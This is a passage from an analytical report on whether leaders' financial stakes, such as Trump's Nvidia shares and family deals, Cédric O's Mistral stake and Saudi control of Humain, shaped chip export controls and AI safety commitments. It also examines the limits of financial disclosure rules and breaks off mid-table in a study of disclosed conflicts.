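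The indirect evidence is mixed. The Emiratis paid a high price for a young company and put G42's leaders on its board. BIS then promised favourable reviews to only one company, MGX, without explaining why. But Saudi Arabia got the same approval in November 2025, the Biden administration had already begun working with G42, and the UAE offered Washington wartime help and a great deal of investment. Trump had also made selling American technology abroad a general policy, so he had reasons to sell chips to the UAE that didn't depend on his family's money.

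The UAE would therefore probably have obtained a large chip agreement without the stake. The stake is more likely to have influenced the details, where an official could grant a favour with little political risk. Without it, G42 might have had to keep applying for each licence, or MGX might have gone unmentioned. The drafts of the July 2026 rule would be especially useful because they should show who added the sentence about MGX, when, and what reason they gave colleagues.

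## Case record: the US president's Nvidia shares and chip sales to China

One of Trump's financial stakes in American chip policy involves no foreign partner. His investment accounts hold shares in Nvidia, whose sales to China depend on his administration's export controls. The accounts bought the shares as other investors do, and nobody has suggested that Nvidia gave them to him.

### What the filings show

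Trump owned at least $12m of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). He may have owned much more, because American officials report their assets in broad bands of value. Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, put his holding between $12.5m and $58m, up from between $615,000 and $1.3m a year earlier. On those figures it grew more than ninefold, so most of the increase must have come from buying shares rather than from a rising price.

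A *Washington Post* review of later trades suggested that the president held between $13m and $62m in Nvidia shares at the end of August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m* (2026). The news outlet LiveMint estimated the stake at $4.5m to $57.7m, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (2026).

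CNBC counted at least 103 trades of Nvidia shares in Trump's accounts between January 2025 and August 2026, worth $27m to $97.5m in total (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M*). One purchase, worth $5m to $25m, accounts for more than a quarter of the difference between those two totals.

News outlets give different totals for the president's Nvidia purchases in September 2026. In *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*, Mollman (2026) put them at up to $380,000, whereas Reuters' headline was *Trump bought up to US$265,000 of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows* (2026). EconoTimes lists the filing's four purchases, and their upper limits add up to $380,000. Reuters' total would match if it left out two of them, one of up to $100,000 and one of up to $15,000.

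### The decisions on sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, one of Nvidia's older chips, and Nvidia later reported a $4.5bn charge. The administration eased the restrictions in July. In August Trump confirmed a deal that gives the government 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China.

On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, and that the government would collect a 25 per cent fee. BIS then replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026.

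Under the January rule, the exporter must certify that supplying China won't delay any American order, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. The buyer must keep out remote users whom the United States has barred. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes any laboratory with a financial interest in a party to the sale. Trump, who had announced the policy, owned shares in the exporter and faced no such restriction.

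BIS said the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Trump also had reasons that did not depend on his portfolio. The fees bring in public revenue, and Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had unusual access to him. CNBC counted at least 15 times that the two met or appeared together after Trump returned to office.

The fees are some evidence against a purely financial motive, because they reduce what Nvidia's shareholders earn from each sale. A president who cared only about the share price would have let Nvidia keep the money, although he may have needed the fees to defend the sales politically.

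### Trades near the decisions

CNBC compared the dates of the trades with events that mattered to Nvidia.

| Event | Nearby trades in Trump's accounts |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January 2025: Trump and Huang first meet at the White House | Bought $1m–$5m two days before |
| August 2025: Trump confirms the 15% deal | Bought $5m–$25m a week later |
| 8 December 2025: Trump says China can buy the H200 | Sold up to $1m four days before, bought more the day after |
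| 13 January 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review | Bought $500,001–$1m a week before |
| 13 May 2026: the secretary of state reportedly briefs Trump on Huang's ties to a suspected Chinese spy | Sold $500,001–$1m five days later, with smaller purchases before and after |

Democrats have focused on the January 2026 purchase. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Robert Garcia wrote to Trump that the purchase came a week before the H200 policy was announced, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026). But Trump himself had announced the policy four weeks before the purchase, so anyone could have bought shares on the news. The accounts sold shares in December, when advance knowledge would have been valuable.

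NOTUS reported that on the same day in January the accounts bought $50,000 to $100,000 of stock in AMD, a rival chip maker that also gained permission to sell to China. An account copying a market index would also have bought both stocks, in rough proportion to the companies' market values, and Nvidia was worth more than ten times as much as AMD. Buying both is therefore not clear evidence of a bet on the policy of allowing chip sales to China.

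The May sale looks worse, because bad news about Huang could be expected to hurt the shares. The White House disputed the *New York Times* report of the briefing, and Trump denied that the briefing took place. The smaller purchases around the same time would be odd if somebody had traded on the briefing.

The accounts averaged one Nvidia trade every six days, so some trades were bound to fall near important dates. If the trades had been timed at random, the chance of at least one in the week before any given date would have been about 70 per cent. Trades come in clusters, so the true figure is lower, but coincidences would still be common. CNBC found no evidence in the filings that Trump directed the trades.

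### The index-fund defence

The White House says that Trump does not choose his investments. Its spokesman Davis Ingle told ABC News that outside institutions hold the portfolio in discretionary accounts, in which the manager makes the decisions. He said that computer models copy recognised indexes, such as the Schwab 1000, which covers about a thousand large American companies, and that neither Trump nor his family could direct or influence any trade. The Trump Organization said that Trump and his family get no advance notice of trades, according to CBS News' *3,600 stock trades in 3 months* (2026). Trump told *60 Minutes*, "I have no idea what the hell they're buying."

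On this account, Trump owns a lot of Nvidia stock because anyone with a lot of money in American shares does. ABC News noted that Nvidia is a common holding and a small part of his portfolio.

Much of the trading fits that description. Lee, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's 3,711 trades point to multiple stock-market strategies*, examined a filing for the first quarter of 2026. The second-busiest day was 23 March, when several indexes changed their membership and an index-tracking account would have needed to trade. Other trades looked like tax-loss harvesting, in which an investor sells shares that have fallen to reduce a tax bill. An investment executive also told them that about 90 per cent of the companies belong to the Russell 3000 index, but this is weaker evidence because the index covers most of the American market and almost any large portfolio would overlap with it.

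It is harder to explain the 625 trades that the filing labels "unsolicited", meaning the broker did not initiate them. Nearly all took place in March, and most were purchases. An outside manager could have placed the orders, so the label doesn't show that Trump did. An economist who studies trading by politicians told Lee and colleagues that he had found no strong evidence of Trump beating the market.

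Investment professionals consulted by CBS News disagreed about the trades. David Salem, a portfolio manager, saw ordinary tax-loss harvesting and no sign of insider trading. Eric Diton, who has advised wealthy clients for 40 years, could think of no reason for so many trades, but doubted that a president could be making them himself.

Eric Trump went further than the White House, writing that the family's assets were in a blind trust and invested in broad market indexes, Fortune (2026) reported. The filings list individual companies, whereas an index fund would take up a single line, as Moneywise objected. This doesn't rule out index investing, because wealthy investors can copy an index by owning its shares directly. But the blind trust claim is wrong, because the president signs reports naming the shares he owns, and much of his wealth is in a revocable trust whose sole trustee is his son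 Donald Trump Jr.

Trump's Nvidia shares could influence policy if he knows he owns them, even if outside managers choose every trade. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told *Newsweek* that outside managers may ease worries about trading on secret information but do nothing about conflicts of interest.

It is hard to establish what Trump knew about his Nvidia shares when he made the main decisions. His annual report for 2025, which revealed the large holding, came out in June 2026. Earlier filings in his second term had shown mostly bond trades, according to CBS News. In May 2026, four months after the H200 rule, he signed a report that listed 15 Nvidia trades. He could have asked his managers or his sons at any time, though nobody has shown that he did. By November 2026, when he campaigned for Huang's return, the press had been reporting on the shares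 for months.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Officials can also favour a company by enforcing rules leniently. Megaspeed, a computing company based in Singapore, bought more than $4.8bn of Nvidia's advanced chips after June 2024, according to a letter from Democratic senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Commerce investigators suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

The inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. The newspaper relied mostly on unnamed officials, who said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The case later moved to the Justice Department, apparently at that department's request, according to Public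 Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a different account in a joint statement. They said investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement did not mention the lawyer's reported contact with investigators, but a Commerce spokesperson has said the department acted "strictly by the book". As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges.

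A transfer to prosecutors can mean that the government is taking a case more seriously. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, two months before its lawyer's reported contact, so ending the inquiry would not have brought new sales to that customer. Ending it might still have spared Nvidia a penalty or embarrassing findings about earlier sales. The two departments also cited charges against seventeen defendants in six other smuggling investigations.

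The *Washington Post* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held off on restricting a company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Stake in Nvidia Grew to as Much as $62 Million* (2026).

None of these accounts shows that Trump intervened in the inquiry or that his shares affected it. If officials did go easy on Nvidia, they may have done so because it is one of the country's most valuable companies or because its chief executive was the president's friend, and either reason would have applied even if Trump had owned no stock.

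### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it. Days later Nvidia's board said it was not considering his return, but on 23 November it reinstated him. "I spoke to them," Trump said of the board. "And I convinced them." Madhani and Rugaber reported that Vice President JD Vance, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped persuade the directors.

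Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent that day, adding about $950bn to its market value, according to The News International's *Trump faces scrutiny for making millions from Nvidia stock* (2026).

Trump's gain can only be estimated. If his accounts kept the same number of shares after August, and the price after the rebound was about the same as at the end of August, his holding would have been worth $9.9m to $47.1m before the rise and $13m to $62m after it, a gain of about $3m to $15m. The upper figure matches the one in press reports.

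The second assumption may overstate the gain. A 31.5 per cent rise that added $950bn implies Nvidia was worth about $4tn afterwards, well below the $5.8tn it had reached in early October. If the price at the end of August was closer to October's, the gain was nearer $2m to $10m.

CNBC estimated that the portfolio gained up to $38.5m that day on shares in Nvidia and 24 related companies, assuming the holdings had not changed since September, according to Political Wire's *Trump Faced $104 Million in Nvidia-Linked Stock Losses* (2026).

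ABC News noted that the rise recovered nearly all of what Nvidia's shares had lost since Huang resigned, so Trump ended up about as rich as he had been on 12 November. The financial motive remains, because he would have been millions of dollars poorer if Huang had stayed away and the shares had stayed down.

But he had several other motives. Madhani and Rugaber wrote that he had staked the country's growth on AI, feared that a Chinese firm would hire Huang, and was loyal to an adviser who had also given generously to his White House ballroom project. He watches the stock market closely, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 per cent that day. He has also intervened in other companies, taking government stakes in Intel and US Steel. He would probably have pressed for Huang's return even if he had owned no Nvidia shares.

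The most worrying part of the episode for export controls is the security assurance. Trump said American officials had told Nvidia that Huang was not a national security risk. The officials may have been right, but the criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open. Prosecutors may now find it harder to pursue evidence that contradicts the assurance.

### How a shareholding differs from a payment

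Even at $62m, Trump's holding would be only about a thousandth of one per cent of Nvidia at the company's October valuation. If the H200 decision had raised the share price by a hypothetical 5 per cent, he would have gained between $0.65m and $3.1m. Without checks, the Varran president in the earlier example would accept a public loss of up to $155m for $3.1m, compared with $3bn for Osk's $60m. The first payment in the World Liberty deal reportedly brought Trump family entities $187m.

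Nvidia also has no control over the money. The Emirati investors still owed half of the purchase price when Trump took office, but Nvidia can't withhold his shares, and it can't raise their value without raising it for every other shareholder. This makes a bargain much less likely. His stake is still a risk, because Tahoun's study of Congress suggests that companies can rely on politicians who own their shares even without a bargain.

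A broad portfolio weakens the incentive further. Trump's accounts have also traded heavily in Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which need many AI chips and might prefer that fewer be sold to China. But CNBC's estimate for the 25 companies suggests that much of the portfolio gains when Nvidia does.

The administration has also made decisions that hurt Nvidia. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, after Trump's accounts had bought at least $1m of the stock. Mollman reported that on 16 November 2026 it announced new limits on chips reaching Chinese companies through Southeast Asia. Trump probably still owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock at the time. The November limits are weaker evidence than they seem that his shares did not influence policy, because they came four days after Huang resigned amid allegations of Chinese spying, when doing nothing would have hurt the administration politically.

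An index-like portfolio is also hard to investigate. Anyone studying the Emirati stake can compare the UAE with Saudi Arabia, but Trump's accounts hold shares in most large American chip companies, so there are few others to compare with Nvidia. AMD received the same treatment as Nvidia, and the accounts owned shares in both.

A better test is whether policy changed as the holding grew. The administration turned towards allowing sales in July 2025, before the accounts bought $5m to $25m of Nvidia stock in August, so the shares are unlikely to explain why Trump changed the policy. They could still make him reluctant to reverse it. The clearest sign of that would be if intelligence agencies warned that H200s were reaching the Chinese military and the administration kept allowing the sales without anyone in the government being able to explain why.

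## Case record: commitments on AI safety

The public record on AI safety promises is much thinner than the record on chips. A chip decision usually produces a dated rule or a licence for a known quantity of goods, and investors can estimate its value. Few governments have made binding promises about AI safety, so leaders have had few opportunities to break one for money, and nobody has published evidence that a leader did. The American promise most closely related to Trump's own holdings dates only from September 2026.

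### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

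The companies set no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

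Nobody has clear authority to enforce the accord. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also called it "almost like a constitution", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Unlike the accord, a constitution normally gives a court or legislature the power to act against violations. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, can set dates and ask questions, but the companies are free to withdraw.

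Two authorities outside the accord might act if a company broke its commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, although it would have to show that a lapse in internal controls had misled consumers. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and its attorney general can seek fines of up to $1m per violation. The California law is the stronger check on a financially entangled president, because he does not control the people who enforce it.

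### A president's shares in a signatory

Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor finds that one signatory's monitoring has failed. Fixing it would delay a profitable model, and the company's shares would probably fall. The task force could press the company, publicise the failure or do nothing. A president who owned shares in the company would gain a little if the task force did nothing. Quiet inaction is hard to block or punish, so even a small stake could be enough to make him allow it if he also thought the danger was small.

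Trump has stakes in some of the signatories. Besides his Nvidia shares, his accounts bought up to $315,000 of SpaceX shares and debt in September, the month of the accord, Mollman reported. If SpaceX shares fell by 10 per cent, he would lose at most about $31,500 on those purchases, a trivial sum for a billionaire. His Nvidia holding is much larger, but Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to AI developers. A bad audit of its own models would therefore cost it little, while a rule that slowed the whole industry could cost it a great deal.

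The family's wider investments also give it more of an interest in fast AI growth generally than in protecting any one signatory from its auditor. Trump owned millions of dollars' worth of investments in data-centre companies and their suppliers at the end of 2025, according to CREW's *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock*. His sons are officers of firms that invest alongside Nvidia in several technology companies, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Family's Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026). The White House says outside institutions choose the president's investments.

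There is no evidence yet that these interests have affected enforcement, and there could hardly be any, because the first deadline is 31 December 2026. The accord's lack of penalties is some evidence of reluctance to regulate, but a simpler explanation is that companies rarely include fines when they draft their own obligations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support, according to reports by Semafor and Politico that Stan (2026) summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text leaves open the possibility that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

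As with chips, the timing of the policy changes does not match the growth of the president's holdings. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). His Nvidia shares had been worth at most $1.3m a few weeks earlier, and the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. By May 2026, when he owned far more Nvidia stock, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). If his shares had determined policy, it should have loosened as they grew. They may still have limited the turn towards caution. In September, days before he signed the accord, he was still dismissing guardrails and saying that a "strong president" was enough,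 according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Safeguards as Family Investments Grow* (2026).

Trump's accounts also bought technology shares on the day he announced his AI Action Plan, which favoured light regulation, in July 2025, as Cooper (2026) reported in *Donald Trump bought a bunch of tech stock*. The date proves little, because the January order had given officials 180 days to produce the plan, so investors had known for months roughly when to expect it.

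Possible conflicts of interest are better documented for government contracts than for safety rules. Fifteen companies linked to the investments of Trump's two eldest sons received about $3.2bn in federal contracts, investments and loans, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited by the Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026) in *川普政府加速AI布局 家族投資與政府合約引發利益衝突討論*. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. Nobody has found that the companies or the family broke the law, and a defence contract would in any case be weak evidence of whether officials would ignore a failed safety audit.

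### Cédric O and Mistral

The best-documented European case concerns binding rules and a former minister's stake in an AI company. Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs from 2019 to May 2022, and before that had been treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. In 2023 he became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral AI, a new Paris company that builds large language models. The French magazine *Capital* reported that December that he had paid about €176 for shares that were worth around €23m after a funding round. The shares amounted to a little over 1 per cent of the company. Founders and early advisers often buy shares for almost nothing, so the size of the gain is not suspicious in itself.

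O was never a head of state or government, and he held no ministerial office while he owned the shares. He therefore had no ministerial decisions for the shares to influence, but they could influence how he used his reputation and contacts.

The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted obligations for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In June 2023 O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. He later argued publicly that the rules could kill Mistral. In September he and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined a committee advising the French prime minister on generative AI. In November France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of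 conduct that would carry no penalties at first.

O denied having a conflict of interest and said he had respected the conditions set by the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, the French ethics regulator. When he left government, the authority barred him for three years from lobbying ministers who had served alongside him and officials he had supervised. No public ruling has found that he broke these conditions. But the conditions left him free to write articles, organise open letters and make his case in Brussels, and they did not stop the government from seeking his advice. Élisabeth Borne, the prime minister who set up the committee, had been a minister at the same time as O.

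His side lost the main argument. Under the December 2023 agreement, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Critics of strict rules won some concessions. Developers who release their models openly, as Mistral did with its first ones, are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

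It is hard to tell how much O changed the French position. France proposed obligations for general-purpose AI in early 2022, when it chaired the negotiations between member states and O was still a minister. It reversed its position after he acquired the stake, but also after ChatGPT had made these models commercially important and France had gained a company that might compete. Germany, which had its own company to protect, Aleph Alpha, and no known tie to O, took the same side in November 2023. France would therefore probably have resisted the rules without him. His shares gave him a strong reason to argue against the rules, and a French minister who heard that argument from a former colleague may have had trouble separating O's view of the national interest from his interest as a shareholder.

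### When the ruler chairs the company

In some monarchies, the leader controls an AI company through the state rather than through personal shares. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 and chairs it. He also chairs its owner, the Public Investment Fund, which is the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. In addition, he heads the board of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which sets much of the country's AI policy. In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoon similarly chairs both the AI company G42 and the Abu Dhabi council responsible for AI policy.

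This is a doubtful case of financial entanglement, because Humain's profits legally belong to the Saudi state, not the prince. But it is hard for outsiders to tell the state's money from the prince's in an absolute monarchy, where no elected parliament votes on the budget. The conflict of duties is much clearer, because if the Saudi authority found that Humain had released a dangerous model, it would have to act against a company that shares its chairman.

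Research on more ordinary public bodies suggests this is a real problem. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States under the same clean-air and drinking-water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Those regulators were at least separate organisations in a democracy. However, a town's water company may break rules because it cannot afford repairs, and Humain is unlikely to be short of money.

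One-person control also has an advantage for safety. If the crown prince became convinced that a model was dangerous, he could stop Humain from releasing it the same day, without delay from lobbies or courts. A Saudi safety promise therefore depends almost entirely on what he wants at the time, and outsiders have little besides his record by which to judge it.

Foreign governments can make some of these promises more credible. The United States attached security and reporting conditions to Humain's chips, and it can refuse to send more if the company breaks those conditions. This gives the prince a reason to guard the chips, whatever his own regulator does. A promise to test Humain's models would have no such backing unless Washington also made testing a condition of supply. Enforcement would then depend on an American president, and the current one has relatives with Saudi business ties.

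### Lobbying and national rivalry

Governments often adopt weak rules even when nobody in power is known to have a relevant financial stake. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk, and the text Parliament approved that month did not treat them that way. No European leader is known to have owned part of OpenAI. Lobbying also explains the White House accord well, since the companies wrote most of it and its terms are about what one would expect from them.

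Rivalry between countries better explains the broad direction of American policy. The Action Plan presented AI as a race for global dominance, mainly against China. A government that believes this will hesitate to slow its own companies, but it will also tighten the rules when a model looks like a threat to national security. That fits the change in 2026, which followed the arrival of models unusually good at finding security flaws. A private stake in AI companies would not have given Trump a reason to become a gatekeeper.

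The explanations are hard to separate in practice because one person can make several of the arguments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports Huang's statement that Trump answers his texts at any hour. Huang was also arguing in Washington that chip restrictions had not slowed Chinese AI. He was lobbying for his company by appealing to national rivalry, and the president he was texting owned the company's shares. A leader with a stake in a company may need less persuading. Appeals to rivalry can also make a company seem more representative of its country than it is. In February 2024, soon after France had defended Mistral as a European champion, the company announced a partnership with Microsoft.

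The auditors' first findings should provide better evidence than anything available now. If the task force ignores failures at all six companies, lobbying or rivalry would be enough to explain it. The president's private stake would become a more likely explanation if officials pressed companies in which he had no shares but stayed quiet about similar failures at companies he partly owned. With only six signatories, even that pattern could be chance, and outsiders may never see it because the accord does not require anyone to publish the audits.

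## Disclosure: what experiments, country comparisons and filings show

Disclosure, the publication of an official's assets, income or trades, is probably the mildest remedy for financial entanglement, because the leader keeps both the asset and the power to decide. Its value depends on other people noticing a suspicious decision and responding, which raises the expected penalty in the earlier model.

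### What an American president must report

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires the president to file a financial report by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. Extensions can add up to 90 days. A new president must also file within 30 days of taking office, unless he has already filed as a candidate. The president must report any trade in securities worth more than $1,000 within 30 days of hearing about it, and no later than 45 days after it happened. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which reviews the reports, then has 30 days to make them available. A trade can therefore lawfully stay out of public view for 75 days.

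Filers report most values as ranges. Above $1m, the bands for assets and trades are $1m to $5m, $5m to $25m, $25m to $50m, and anything over $50m. Trump reported his 15.75 billion World Liberty tokens as worth "over $50 million", but the newsletter writer Molly White valued them at more than $920m at the market price in *Trump's $1.4 billion crypto disclosure*. She noted that he could not have sold them all at that price, because so large a sale would crash the price.

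The law also leaves out much that matters for entanglement. It covers the president's spouse and dependent children, so adult children such as Eric Trump don't file. The U.S. Code requires some officials to name anyone who paid them more than $5,000, but only in their first report, and it exempts elected officials. An entry for a family company gives its name and the income from it, but usually doesn't show where the money came from.

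Money that stays inside a family company may not appear in disclosures either. *President Trump's Crypto Income And How We Track It* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, cites a Reuters estimate that World Liberty's token sales brought the Trump family about $1.45bn. Trump's reports for 2024 and 2025 show about $584m from those sales. The think tank attributes the gap mainly to money that his companies had not yet passed on to him or had allocated to relatives. His relatives own 30 per cent of the family company involved, which would explain some of the gap, and the Reuters figure is partly an estimate of private sales.

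Trump's report for 2025 runs to 927 pages, and the Trump Organization called it "one of the most comprehensive financial disclosure reports ever submitted". He gave exact sums for some items where the law would probably have allowed "greater than $5,000,000".

### The Emirati stake as a test

The sale of 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial to investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon is a good test of these rules, because it was large, foreign and relevant to a pending government decision. The family signed the deal on 16 January 2025, but the public learned of it only a year later, from the Wall Street Journal, after the main chip decisions of 2025.

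| Filing | What it could show about the stake |
| --- | --- |
| Report on taking office | Nothing, because Trump had already filed as a candidate and owed no new report |
| Reports of trades | Nothing, because the duty applies to a president and Trump was still president-elect |
| Annual report for 2024, posted in June 2025 | The position on 31 December 2024, when the family company held 75% and unnamed "Third Parties" held 25% |
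| Annual report for 2025, released on 30 June 2026 | A family stake of 38.25% and $262.5m of income from selling equity, with no buyer named |

The sale fell into a gap between the rules for candidates and the rules for presidents. If the family had signed 17 days earlier, the sale would have belonged in the report for 2024, but even that report would have come out after the May 2025 framework.

By July 2026 a careful reader could have worked out the size of the deal from the filings alone. The family's stake fell from 75 per cent to 38.25 per cent, 51 per cent of its former size, so the new owners must have taken 49 per cent. Trump owns 70 per cent of the family company, which was entitled to 75 per cent of the sale proceeds, so his $262.5m implies a total price of $500m. Both figures match the Journal's account.

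The Emirati side had probably paid the second half of the price by the end of 2025, while Trump was president and his government was deciding on chips. Trump's share of the first half would have been about $131m, and he reported twice that for the year. Alternatively, his accountants may have recorded the whole price when the family signed.

The filing does not link these numbers to Abu Dhabi, because it describes the buyers only as "new member(s)". White notes that the public knows of the Emirati link only because of the Journal's reporting. Opponents with a strong motive to look had been relying on public sources. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), published eleven days before the Journal's article, listed two publicly announced token purchases, of $25m and $100m, by two firms based in the UAE.

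The filing rules therefore failed this test. The filings confirmed the size of the deal after a newspaper had described it, and they never identified the buyer. A family with more discreet associates might have kept the deal secret.

### Late reports of share trades

The rules on share trades are stricter, but Trump has repeatedly missed their deadlines. In May 2026 OGE certified a report of more than 3,600 trades from the first quarter, according to JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026). The form marks every trade as reported more than 30 days after the filer received notice of it, so slow paperwork by the outside managers doesn't explain the delay, although the number of trades may.

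These trades included sales of Microsoft and Amazon shares in February, worth $5m to $25m each. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump paid a $200 late fee and had paid for the same lapse before. The fee was at most 0.002 per cent of the value of the two sales. In late June he paid another late fee, which an official noted by hand on the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026). The office received that report 73 days after trades made on 17 April.

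Reports filed on time would have helped only a little. Trump's accounts bought Nvidia shares on 6 January 2026, a week before the government adopted its new policy on selling H200 chips to China. The legal deadline for reporting the purchase was 20 February, more than five weeks after the policy took effect, and the report came out in May. Trump signed the report of his September trades on 1 November, and OGE published it on 19 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump bought thousands of dollars worth of Nvidia stock in September*. During the argument over Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia, the public therefore knew roughly what Trump had owned two months earlier. That was enough for reporters to ask about a conflict of interest, but not to work out how much he stood to gain that week.

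Late reporting is weak evidence of concealment. Someone trying to hide a trade would leave it out, and an outside firm that trades thousands of stocks creates a lot of paperwork. But according to the 2025 report, Trump's previous one "inadvertently omitted" licensing deals for watches, sneakers and fragrances, which his businesses had advertised widely. Anyone who relies on the filings has to allow for honest mistakes as well as deliberate gaps.

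The U.S. Code allows a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for knowingly and wilfully failing to report, and up to a year in prison for falsifying a report. The Office of Government Ethics must refer suspected cases to the attorney general, who decides whether to sue or prosecute. The president appoints and can dismiss the attorney general.

### Registers of company owners

A register of company owners might identify a family company's investors if the president's filings don't. In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, Congress required most American companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network which people controlled them or owned at least 25 per cent of them. Lawsuits delayed the main deadline until 21 March 2025. On that day the Treasury issued a rule exempting every company formed in the United States, more than 99 per cent of those the Act had covered.

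Under the original rules, World Liberty's holding company would probably have had to name anyone who held 49 per cent of it. The Delaware company the Emirati side used for the purchase might also have had to name its owner. The Treasury could then have had Tahnoon's name on file in the spring of 2025. This is not certain, because the Act exempted many kinds of company, including some investment funds.

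The public would still have learned nothing, because Congress had made the register confidential. Police, prosecutors and some banks could have searched it, but only with a reason. The exemption is also weak evidence that anyone was trying to protect this deal, because small-business groups had fought the Act in court for years and the rule freed millions of small businesses, including plumbers and landlords, from the same paperwork.

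Other countries have made such registers public. Since 2016 anyone has been able to look up the main owners of a British company online, free of charge, though the registrar had little power to check what companies entered until Parliament strengthened that power in 2023. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to member states' registers, holding that it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A public register can also miss an investor who stays just under the threshold. But a 49 per cent stake would have been far above it, and a reporter could have found either the stake or a false filing on a register like the British one.

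### What disclosure does to the person who discloses

All of this assumes that telling people about a conflict of interest helps them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins. Students guessed how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from another student who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when the guess was high, and half of these knew the guesser would be told how they were paid.

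| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
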